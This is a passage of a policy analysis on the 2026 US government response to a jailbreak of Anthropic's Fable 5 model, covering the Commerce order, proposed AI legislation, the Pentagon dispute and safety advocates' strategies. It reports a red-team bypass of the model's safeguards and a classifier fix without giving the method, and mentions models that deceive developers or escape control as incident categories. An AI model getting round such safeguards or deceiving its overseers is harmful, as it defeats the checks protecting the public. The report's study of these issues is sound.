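Campaign groups wanted stricter rules than those in Anthropic's framework. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others signed a letter asking the Senate to have the government, not the companies, write binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Under Anthropic's framework, each developer would write its own safety plan, and the government would mainly check whether the developer had followed it and how the evaluator judged the risks. The groups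 also wanted compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws.

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. A Columbia professor quoted by Stanton expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, but a University of Michigan professor thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

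### Existing law in China and Europe

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment before the public release of generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Chinese companies have still produced strong models. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without filing.

The European Union does not require approval before release. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

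Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. This is close to what Anthropic proposed for the United States, including the 10^25 figure. Such a law in the United States would therefore add less burden for companies that already sell in Europe than its opponents suggest.

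### The June finding under Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's text is detailed enough to work out what might have happened to Fable 5 if the text had been law. Suppose Congress had passed it in 2025, with the option of agency review and all the suggested safeguards, so that evaluators were already working by June 2026.

Fable 5 would almost certainly have been covered. Anthropic does not publish its training figures, but Perkins Coie estimated that the best models of January 2025 had already used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's revenue was also far above the minimum.

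Under the framework, Anthropic would have tested Fable 5 and published the results when it released the model on 9 June. An independent evaluator would have reviewed the company's latest six-monthly risk report, which might have been written before Fable 5 was finished. The framework doesn't require a company to wait for the evaluator's review before releasing a model. Amodei's comparison with aircraft implies a stricter rule, since an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of plane until the regulator has certified it.

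Amazon reported its bypass on 11 June. The framework would not have required Anthropic to tell the agency, because it defines only four kinds of incident as reportable: stolen or maliciously altered weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. Nobody had used the bypass to hurt anyone. Even if the incident had been reportable, Anthropic would have had 15 days, until 26 June, to report it.

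Amazon could still have gone to the agency directly, but the agency could not have acted on its own view of the danger. It would have needed one of four violations:

- a required report or evaluation was missing
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working

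Amazon's paper would not have counted as an independent evaluation, because Amazon invests in Anthropic. The agency would have done best to ask the evaluator to examine the bypass. The framework sets no deadline for such a review, but a few days seems realistic for a method that Amazon found in about two days. If the evaluator had confirmed that weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic reported, Fable 5 would probably have stayed on sale while Anthropic trained its new classifier.

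If the evaluator had instead found a catastrophic risk, the agency would have had to sue. If the danger had been imminent, it could have imposed a temporary restriction, which would have lapsed after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic could have asked for fast judicial review, but the framework gives that right only to developers, not to their customers. Legion would therefore have been no better placed than it was in June, though its Canadian staff would have been treated like its American staff.

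This process is much fairer than the one in June, but Anthropic designed it, and under it officials could have done very little on the day they were most worried. Congress could fix that by allowing a short emergency order based on findings from the agency's own testers.

Schiff's bill would have moved the main decision to before 9 June. But that might not have changed the outcome, because Amazon found its bypass after government testers had examined the model. A regulator that had approved the model would have needed the power to suspend its approval. Lieu's bill would probably have been the fastest, but much would have depended on whether an unexploited jailbreak counted as an emergency.

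### Where a statute would be too slow

An agency that must go to court can't respond within hours to a universal jailbreak or a theft of weights. A law can allow for such emergencies by letting the agency issue temporary orders itself, as long as the orders expire quickly and officials have to give reasons. Even an instant order would achieve little against a theft of weights, because the thief would not obey it.

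Building the system would also take a long time. Anthropic would give companies six months after a law passes to hire evaluators, but it admits that a mature profession of evaluators does not yet exist. Khan expects OpenAI's blueprint to take years of work. She cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

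Khan's main worry is that Congress could abolish state laws in a day, while the federal tests meant to replace them might not work for years. California's law is already in force, with penalties. The December bills therefore improve on the June drafts by leaving stronger state laws in place.

A law passed in 2027 would therefore do little about the models of 2027. Until it worked, officials would have to rely on persuasion, the voluntary review and powers such as export controls.

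### Capture, open models and political misuse

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford evaluators, lawyers and reports, while a start-up might not be able to. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint, comparing its tests and audits to a tollbooth that start-ups reach just as they become serious competitors. A regulator that keeps updating its rules will also tend to listen to whoever understands the technology best, usually the largest developers.

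In October, Sacks applied the objection to a bill written by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress. He warned that its threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. The June framework partly addresses his concern, because a start-up that crossed the training threshold would still be exempt until it met the revenue or spending test. His complaint is strong if the October bill dropped that test; otherwise, he is describing a problem for large companies.

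Critics who want more regulation also distrust Anthropic's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares. He thinks the industry should not police itself. Anthropic has also promised substantial money to support its proposals. None of this makes the proposals wrong, and consumer groups with no stake in Anthropic's success want tougher ones. Anthropic's stake is still a good reason for Congress to adopt only the power to block from the company's plan and get the details from somebody else.

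According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks also argues that developers who want to slow down can do so without the government's permission. He is right that they can. Anthropic has postponed a training run, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September. Amodei replies that one company that refuses to slow down could still endanger everyone. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's November essay, but proposed no way to enforce them.

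Open models are a harder problem for any blocking law. Nobody can recall published weights, so the agency would have to decide before release, when it has the least evidence. It would also have to assume that users will train the safeguards away, so an open model would fail a test that an equally capable closed one passed. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison. But applying that test consistently could amount to a ban on the most capable American open models, while people could still download Chinese models of similar ability.

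An agency could avoid some of that harm if it judged a new open model by what it adds to those already available, which is the narrower of Hoefer's two standards. This would protect most open releases as long as Chinese developers keep publishing theirs. It would not protect an American model that was well ahead of the Chinese ones, though the case for blocking such a model is also the strongest.

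A power to license models could also become a way to punish a company the president dislikes. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. All three December bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. Anthropic's framework has better protections than most, since the agency would have to treat equally capable models alike, act only on listed violations, and persuade a judge.

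Supporters can fairly reply that the government has already shown it can take a model off the market, so a statute would mostly add limits. That is true only if Congress also restricts the government's older power under ECRA. Otherwise, an official who lost under the new law could send another is-informed letter under ECRA, where courts have much less power to review the decision.

Thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic's figure of 10^25 operations was already below what the leading models had used eighteen months earlier, and the company expects dangerous models to become trainable with less computation. It proposes reviewing the threshold every year and perhaps switching to a measure of abilities. Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the dangers that worry safety advocates most. Drawing on Anthropic's own voluntary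 safety policy, Amodei concedes that when the list of requirements is fixed, those that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks may not be on the list.

Congress could reduce the problem by setting the process in the statute and letting the regulator set the numerical thresholds. Federal law would normally require the regulator to publish each change, take comments and explain its decision. Those steps take months, during which a new model may appear, but they would give developers and their critics a chance to examine and dispute a threshold before anyone used it to withdraw a model.

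## What cooperation brought Anthropic

Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. Its experience in 2026 is the best-documented evidence on whether working with a government benefits a company, but it is only one case. Anthropic had products to sell and a share sale to prepare, and it was already in a bitter dispute with this administration.

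### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

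On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. A court later released emails between Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. According to *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026), they show that the two sides were fighting over limits on use, not access to Claude.

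The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked one of the designations. She found "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to a CNN report quoted in the military blog post *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). She also found that the Pentagon had acted without giving Anthropic the due process required by the Fifth Amendment.

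On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. It accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a danger, according to a November note from the law firm HSF Kramer. Most AI suppliers can change their models, so the same reasoning might cover many of them. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

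On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Unless it has acted since, one designation is blocked and the other is in force as of December.

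A win might come too late for Anthropic to recover the Pentagon's business. Michael said in September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### Cooperation before June

While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, it was helping other parts of the government. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind Trump's executive order on testing. The officials came from the Treasury, Commerce, the White House's cyber and science offices, and the national-security agencies. The work would have started in late April, about seven weeks after Hegseth's determination.

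Anthropic had also been open about the danger. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company repeatedly warned that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* reports that from April Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos but kept it from the public. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It also gave officials a preview of the model.

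Much of this record comes from Anthropic, and officials saw its behaviour in June differently. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" over the jailbreak had damaged the government's trust. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, but according to Nolan, White House officials heard of it from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, on a call about something else. Anthropic might have kept more of their trust, and the conversation on 12 June might have gone better, if it had called them first with its own assessment.

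### Why Anthropic negotiated

Anthropic went to court within days of the Pentagon's order in March. In June it chose to negotiate, and it had clear commercial reasons to. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, and its customers were turning to rivals while Fable 5 was offline.

A lawsuit would also have been risky. Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling. Judges can issue temporary orders much sooner, but they have little power to review export-control decisions. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies consider whether negotiation would be faster than litigation for them too.

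Anthropic's representatives spent much of June in and out of Washington, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The company also changed who represented it in the talks. Curi (2026) writes in *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration* that personality differences had made the clash worse. She credits co-founder Tom Brown with helping to repair the relationship through several conversations with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

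Negotiating got Anthropic's products back, but it left the legal question open. If another developer received the same letter, it would have no ruling to rely on.

### The terms of 30 June

Anthropic's main technical concession was the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. An attacker who keeps trying could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and anyone monitoring the account should notice a hundred blocked requests. Anthropic also says that the model's responses in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

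The classifier wrongly blocked some harmless requests from programmers, but Anthropic published no figure for these mistakes. It planned to reduce them over the following weeks, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Customers seem to have complained, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the September model as a step towards addressing their feedback on safeguards, among other things.

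Anthropic also listed four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own technical staff will help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the fixes.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.
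- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had long supported outside testing, so it gave up little that it wanted to keep. The largest new costs are probably the staff and computing power, but Anthropic gave no amounts.

Commerce has confirmed less. According to The Next Web, Lutnick said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence and had promised to look for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls after reviewing its national-security concerns.

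Lutnick's three undertakings only partly overlap with Anthropic's four commitments. As reported, the undertakings include nothing about early access, research teams or computing power, which Anthropic may have offered without being asked. The difference matters because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, and outsiders can't tell whether a dispute over computing power, for example, would count as a breach.

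Anthropic is also the only source for the 99% figure and for the claim that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the claim is right about the old safeguards, Commerce had shut down a model that its own experts considered well protected.

### What followed

Relations with Commerce improved quickly. "They've done what we asked," Lutnick told Axios at the start of September, adding that the administration trusted Anthropic. The company released Fable 5.1 that month. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). Investors also remained willing to back the company, which was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press.

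The Pentagon didn't follow Commerce. A day after Lutnick's remarks appeared, Michael announced that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). In October he said the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, Stan reported.

A third agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

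On 26 October, the day Anthropic presented its share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but named only Anthropic (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Anthropic had warned investors in its IPO filing that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm the warning. The confirmation is weak, because OpenAI also received a subpoena and companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of before they sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human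 extinction*, notes that the same filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The inquiry could still make companies less candid. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also helps lead the White House task force that wants developers to report incidents promptly. A company that investigates its own failures thoroughly creates documents that the FTC can demand.

### Three explanations

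Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and sued, and it is still shut out. It accepted Commerce's terms and had its models back in 18 days. Cooperation is the simplest explanation for the difference, but the two departments also wanted very different things. Commerce wanted better safeguards and more testing, which Anthropic already favoured, while the Pentagon wanted it to give up two limits that Anthropic considered essential. The comparison therefore suggests only that a company does well to cooperate when it can live with what the government asks for.

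Other pressures pushed Commerce towards lifting the order. Nearly 150 security professionals had publicly objected, and Legion had sued. One official had said at the start that the lockdown might last only a few weeks, so it might have ended in July without any concessions. All the cooperation before 12 June had failed to prevent the order.

A less comfortable explanation is that Anthropic was punished for its candour. It had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, so officials already had its warning when Amazon got past the safeguards on the same underlying model. Nolan reports that Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. But Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. If other developers conclude that Anthropic was restricted because of what it disclosed, they will say less about what their own models can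 do.

But "punishment" may be the wrong word for what the officials did, because they took a warning seriously. Two weeks later they also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that they cared about what models could do as well as what Anthropic had said about its own models.

The third possibility is that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon explains most of it. Nolan writes that the dispute made the order more likely by deepening hostility to Anthropic among the administration's technology officials. Lin's ruling partly supports this, since she found that the Pentagon had already retaliated against the company for its speech. But she wasn't ruling on Commerce, and David Sacks has denied that the two disputes were connected. The Pentagon dispute also doesn't easily explain why Commerce lifted its order while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court.

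The quarrel seems most useful for explaining how the order began. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes and little benefit of the doubt, whereas they made a request to OpenAI. Anthropic's concessions probably explain more of how the order ended. Candour looks like the weakest explanation of what officials intended, but other companies may still conclude that it was the reason.

Commerce's internal records from 11 and 12 June would help test this. If officials compared Fable 5 with rival models before they acted, the danger probably drove the decision, but if they discussed the Pentagon contract, the quarrel mattered more. The Pentagon lawsuits made similar emails public, but no lawsuit over the June order lasted long enough to do so. Drafts from the negotiations would show whether Commerce moved in response to concessions or was waiting until the government's own defences were ready.

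A second case would be better evidence. If a developer on good terms with the White House refused to withdraw a jailbroken model and Commerce sent it a similar letter within hours, the quarrel with Anthropic would look much less important. Testing whether candour hurts a developer would require a different case, in which a developer had said little about the dangers of a model as capable as Mythos. If officials restricted that model just as severely, Anthropic's warnings probably did the company no harm.

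## How safety advocates should respond: the main positions

Safety advocates have to judge cooperation with a government by whether it makes AI less dangerous, whereas Anthropic could judge it partly by whether the company got its products back. Advocates disagreed about this question in 2026, when an administration that had mocked their concerns suddenly began to share some of them.

### The change of spring 2026

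Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls how officials used to treat AI safety. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the word "safety" out of the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI.

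Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and officials decided that its hacking abilities threatened national security and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change of approach. Later that month, President Trump said after a summit in Beijing that he and Xi Jinping had discussed possible "guardrails" for AI, according to *AISN #73*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. More than 60 of Trump's allies also signed a letter from the campaign group Humans First urging the government to vet every AI model before release.

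Advocates had wanted officials to take the danger seriously, but many had expected different officials with a broader view of the danger. The tests in Trump's June executive order do not cover AI systems that escape their developers' control. Days after he signed it, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The administration was also trying to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought critics had some reason to fear that officials would use licensing to block models they considered "woke", but concluded, "I will settle for the administration taking them seriously now."

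Not everyone would settle for that after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June.

### Engage and shape what officials do

People who favour engagement point out that many officials know little about AI. After the June order, Sacks wrote that a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" had to be serious. In his commentary *American Government Takes Down Claude*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that every usable model has such weaknesses. Anthropic could block the one method Amazon had found, but no developer could guarantee that nobody would find another. Mowshowitz could not tell whether officials were demanding the fix or the guarantee. An adviser they trusted might have persuaded them to ask only for the fix.

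They also argue that early rules tend to last. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, gives an example in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Other federal documents cited it, and some state bills and laws then made it a minimum standard. The 40-bit limit on encryption also shaped software for years, although a committee of experts could find no analysis behind it. But BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. Early rules probably last longest when other people have built on them, so an adviser can do the most good before that happens.

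The last premise is that a hostile reception may teach officials to ignore the subject. The events of 2026 give it little support. Dozens of security professionals attacked the June order, and the administration still finished its review framework, signed an accord with the companies and set up a task force, though officials had their own reasons to worry about hacking. Party loyalty may matter more than politeness. Ball argues that the Biden administration turned many Republicans against AI safety by combining it with racial equity, the environment and other causes, until some wanted to abolish the AI Safety Institute. He hoped that advocates would form narrow alliances with Republicans on major risks and set aside other disagreements.

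If these premises hold, advocates should get to know officials early, explain the technology and help them write better rules. AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), tried this before the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes its staff's months of meetings with senior congressional staff, think-tank researchers and people from the House's AI task force. AE Studio's staff explained how uncertain developers are about the inner workings of their own models, and described security weaknesses at major laboratories. They found that explaining first and asking for specific policies later worked best. Their listeners then began to suggest measures themselves, including more money for the AI Safety Institute.

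AE Studio also found that sincere conservatives made better messengers than people who pretended to be conservative. This is a problem for the field, because fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers in its survey called themselves conservative.

AE Studio's account of the meetings is encouraging, but AE Studio did the persuading itself and doesn't name the officials. It also urged lawmakers to fund the kind of research it does, as it openly acknowledged. The meetings didn't prevent Vance's speech or the renaming of the institute the following year. More people seem to have changed their minds because of Mythos than because of any briefing.

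Briefings may still matter after a shock, because officials turn to people they already know. In June 2026 one of those people was Amazon's chief executive. He could tell them that his researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but he was not a neutral judge of how to respond.

Advocates have a practical reason to engage now. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the September accord between the White House and six companies promises independent audits and "robust internal controls". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for the accord's four main goals on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,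 gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. The audits could seriously test whether a company can control its models or just check its paperwork, and people who understand the difference have a few weeks to make their case.

### Independence and borrowed approval

Advisers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Organisations that rely on official access to models have a stronger reason, because losing access could end their research. Advocates can reduce this pressure by refusing government money, publishing the advice they give, and deciding in advance what would make them leave.

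An adviser to the government can still object to its decisions, as Katie Moussouris did. She sat on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department when she read Amazon's paper, and she publicly attacked the department's order within days. She runs her own company, so losing the committee seat would have hurt her less than losing a job. Staff at CAISI could not have objected publicly if officials had told them to stop publishing.

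A related worry is that officials will use respected advisers to make an arbitrary decision look careful. Advocates can partly address this by stating exactly what they did. For example, someone who tests a jailbreak for the government has not thereby approved of cutting off a Canadian customer. But the public may never hear that distinction if officials control what gets published. The White House has kept its review framework secret since August, so an adviser might not be free to say which recommendations the White House rejected. Before joining such a process, advocates should insist on the right to publish their disagreements, because without it they may lose more influence than they gain.

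### Back oversight but oppose bad tools

Many advocates think that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but that the June order was a terrible way to do it. They don't want companies to decide alone which risks the public must bear. But they think a government will make mistakes, or punish its enemies, if it has no agreed tests, no threshold and nobody checking its work. They conclude that advocates should support the power and publicly oppose its misuse.

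Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports regulation, said that officials should not make decisions of this size "impulsively" or out of "political favoritism", according to *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Ben Murphy of the think tank IFP said a functioning administration would have asked Anthropic for more tests or safeguards before the release. By Anthropic's account, officials had a preview of the model, so they had the chance to ask. AI Village, a community of AI security specialists, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that countries have a right to regulate their companies, but it helped draft the open letter asking Commerce to reconsider.

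Mowshowitz holds this view with more reservations. In *The Once and Future Fable 2*, he calls the new arrangement close to the worst possible licensing regime because it depends on the whims of people who don't understand AI. Yet he thinks that when officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, it should have done so and kept talking while the model was down, even though he considered the request foolish. In *The Once and Future Fable 3*, he writes that the White House needs the power to demand this for a good reason and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

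This would have avoided the June order, or at least delayed it. But if companies always comply, officials may never have to prove anything. Mowshowitz would let a company stop complying once it was clear that the government would not relent soon, but the company would have to guess when that was. A fixed period of a few days would be easier to defend. Officials could use it to show their evidence, and everyone would know when the company would stop complying.

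Officials reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision. Mowshowitz guesses that Amodei would have given way if they had told him outright that refusing would bring export controls that day.

ARI has shown how a group can criticise an administration and still engage with it. In September it led 28 organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, in asking Trump to publish the review framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) thanks him for his efforts on AI, then asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, while accepting that officials may need to keep some parts secret. It also says that Congress needs the text to write good legislation. Despite the letter's polite tone and broad support, the White House had still not published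 the framework by mid-October.

The main difficulty with opposing bad tools is that officials may have no good ones. Congress had passed no law that let officials block Fable 5. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as they believed, opposing the order would have left them with only persuasion. Advocates who take this position should therefore say what officials may do until a law exists. Mowshowitz proposes a voluntary withdrawal while experts examine the evidence, which could at least be used immediately.

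### Keep the state at a distance

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most AI regulation, warns against involving the state. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he describes the June order as part of a growing "centralization of control over advanced computation". He connects it with the larger role for the National Security Agency and talk of the government taking shares in AI companies.

Some people who worry about AI safety similarly conclude that advocates should not help to build government powers to decide who gets the best AI. A reader replying to Mowshowitz argued that any government with such powers will behave like this, whoever is president. The reader wanted safety measures that would work without "wise philosopher kings", and thought developers had to take responsibility for their own models. Officials inherit powers that their predecessors created for other purposes, and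 some will use them to reward friends or punish critics. Voters and courts may also find it harder to restrain a government that controls the most capable AI.

The reaction to the June order gives the argument some support. Several of Trump's allies, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, had strongly opposed AI regulation until a few weeks earlier, but they defended the administration when it restricted Anthropic. Ball accused them of intellectual dishonesty. Judge Rita Lin's finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic is stronger evidence, because she had examined the officials' conduct.

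The government can still intervene if safety advocates stay away. The Commerce Department used a 2018 statute and needed no help from them. Staying away also leaves developers to judge their own products. Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was right about Amazon's jailbreak, warns that a company will probably one day insist its model is fine and be badly wrong. The worry about concentrated power is a good reason to refuse particular things, such as secret lists of approved customers, but advocates would still have to decide what to do about a dangerous model.

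One commenter on *The Once and Future Fable 2* took a partisan position, arguing that responsible AI policy was impossible under Trump, so advocates who needed it before 2029 should use their influence to get him out of office. Another replied that groups that tried this might face severe repercussions and lose whatever influence they had. Such a campaign would also tie AI safety to one party, which Ball thinks is what went wrong under Biden.

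### Build public pressure from outside

Other advocates want much more than officials are offering. They believe that politicians act when voters or events force them to, and that private persuasion is too slow given how quickly AI is developing. They also see worry about AI on both the left and the right. They conclude that advocates should build a movement that neither party can ignore.

*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short appeal for a campaign called Sapiens First, asks policy reformers and grassroots activists to work together despite their "ideological discomfort". It takes as its model the Civil Rights Act, which it says a conservative president passed because a movement supported it. Lyndon Johnson was not a conservative, but he needed Republican votes to pass the Act, so the example still supports a cross-party campaign. Humans First has made a similar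 appeal among Trump's supporters. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The same issue also covers the September accord, which they describe as a set of voluntary commitments.

Campaigners for strict limits were more willing than most to see something useful in the June order. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years, wrote that if an export-control order could come "out of nowhere", a ban on superintelligence could too. He thought the hard part was informing world leaders well enough for them to act sensibly and in time.

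Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was more doubtful. He would welcome an international treaty to stop AI from advancing further, but could not tell on the first day whether this order would help. He disliked that it singled out one company and thought somebody would probably overrule it. He liked that it weakened the belief that no government would dare give AI companies orders, and thought it might make investors more nervous about ever-larger models. Liron Shapira, who also campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the precedent, though he thought the government had carried out the order badly.

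The Center for AI Safety was also partly sympathetic. Its newsletter, *AISN #75*, points out that Anthropic itself had considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. It argues that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, the danger might be large enough to justify intervention if it came from any other technology. The newsletter expects such interventions to become more common and suggests that the government could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development.

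Amazon's method probably gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The findings of Britain's AI Security Institute are a better reason for concern. Mowshowitz writes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5, the institute had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and was making progress towards a universal one.

The order is a weaker precedent for slowing AI down than Soares suggests. Commerce took a finished product away from customers for 18 days but left Anthropic free to train its next model. An international slowdown would need limits on training and considerable trust between countries, while this order treated every foreigner as a risk. Mowshowitz says it is in many ways "the opposite of trying to wisely coordinate for safety". The talks between Trump and Xi are a more promising precedent, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were possible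 only because the United States was ahead.

Public pressure can also produce bad rules, since a demand to vet every model leaves open what to test for and what to do about models that anyone can download. An official under pressure to act quickly may use whatever power is already available, as Commerce did in June. Campaigners can reduce that risk by having a bill ready, with sponsors from both parties. The Future of Life Institute and several consumer groups came closer to this in September, when they asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits and binding standards written by the government.

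### Whether slowing Anthropic raised the risk

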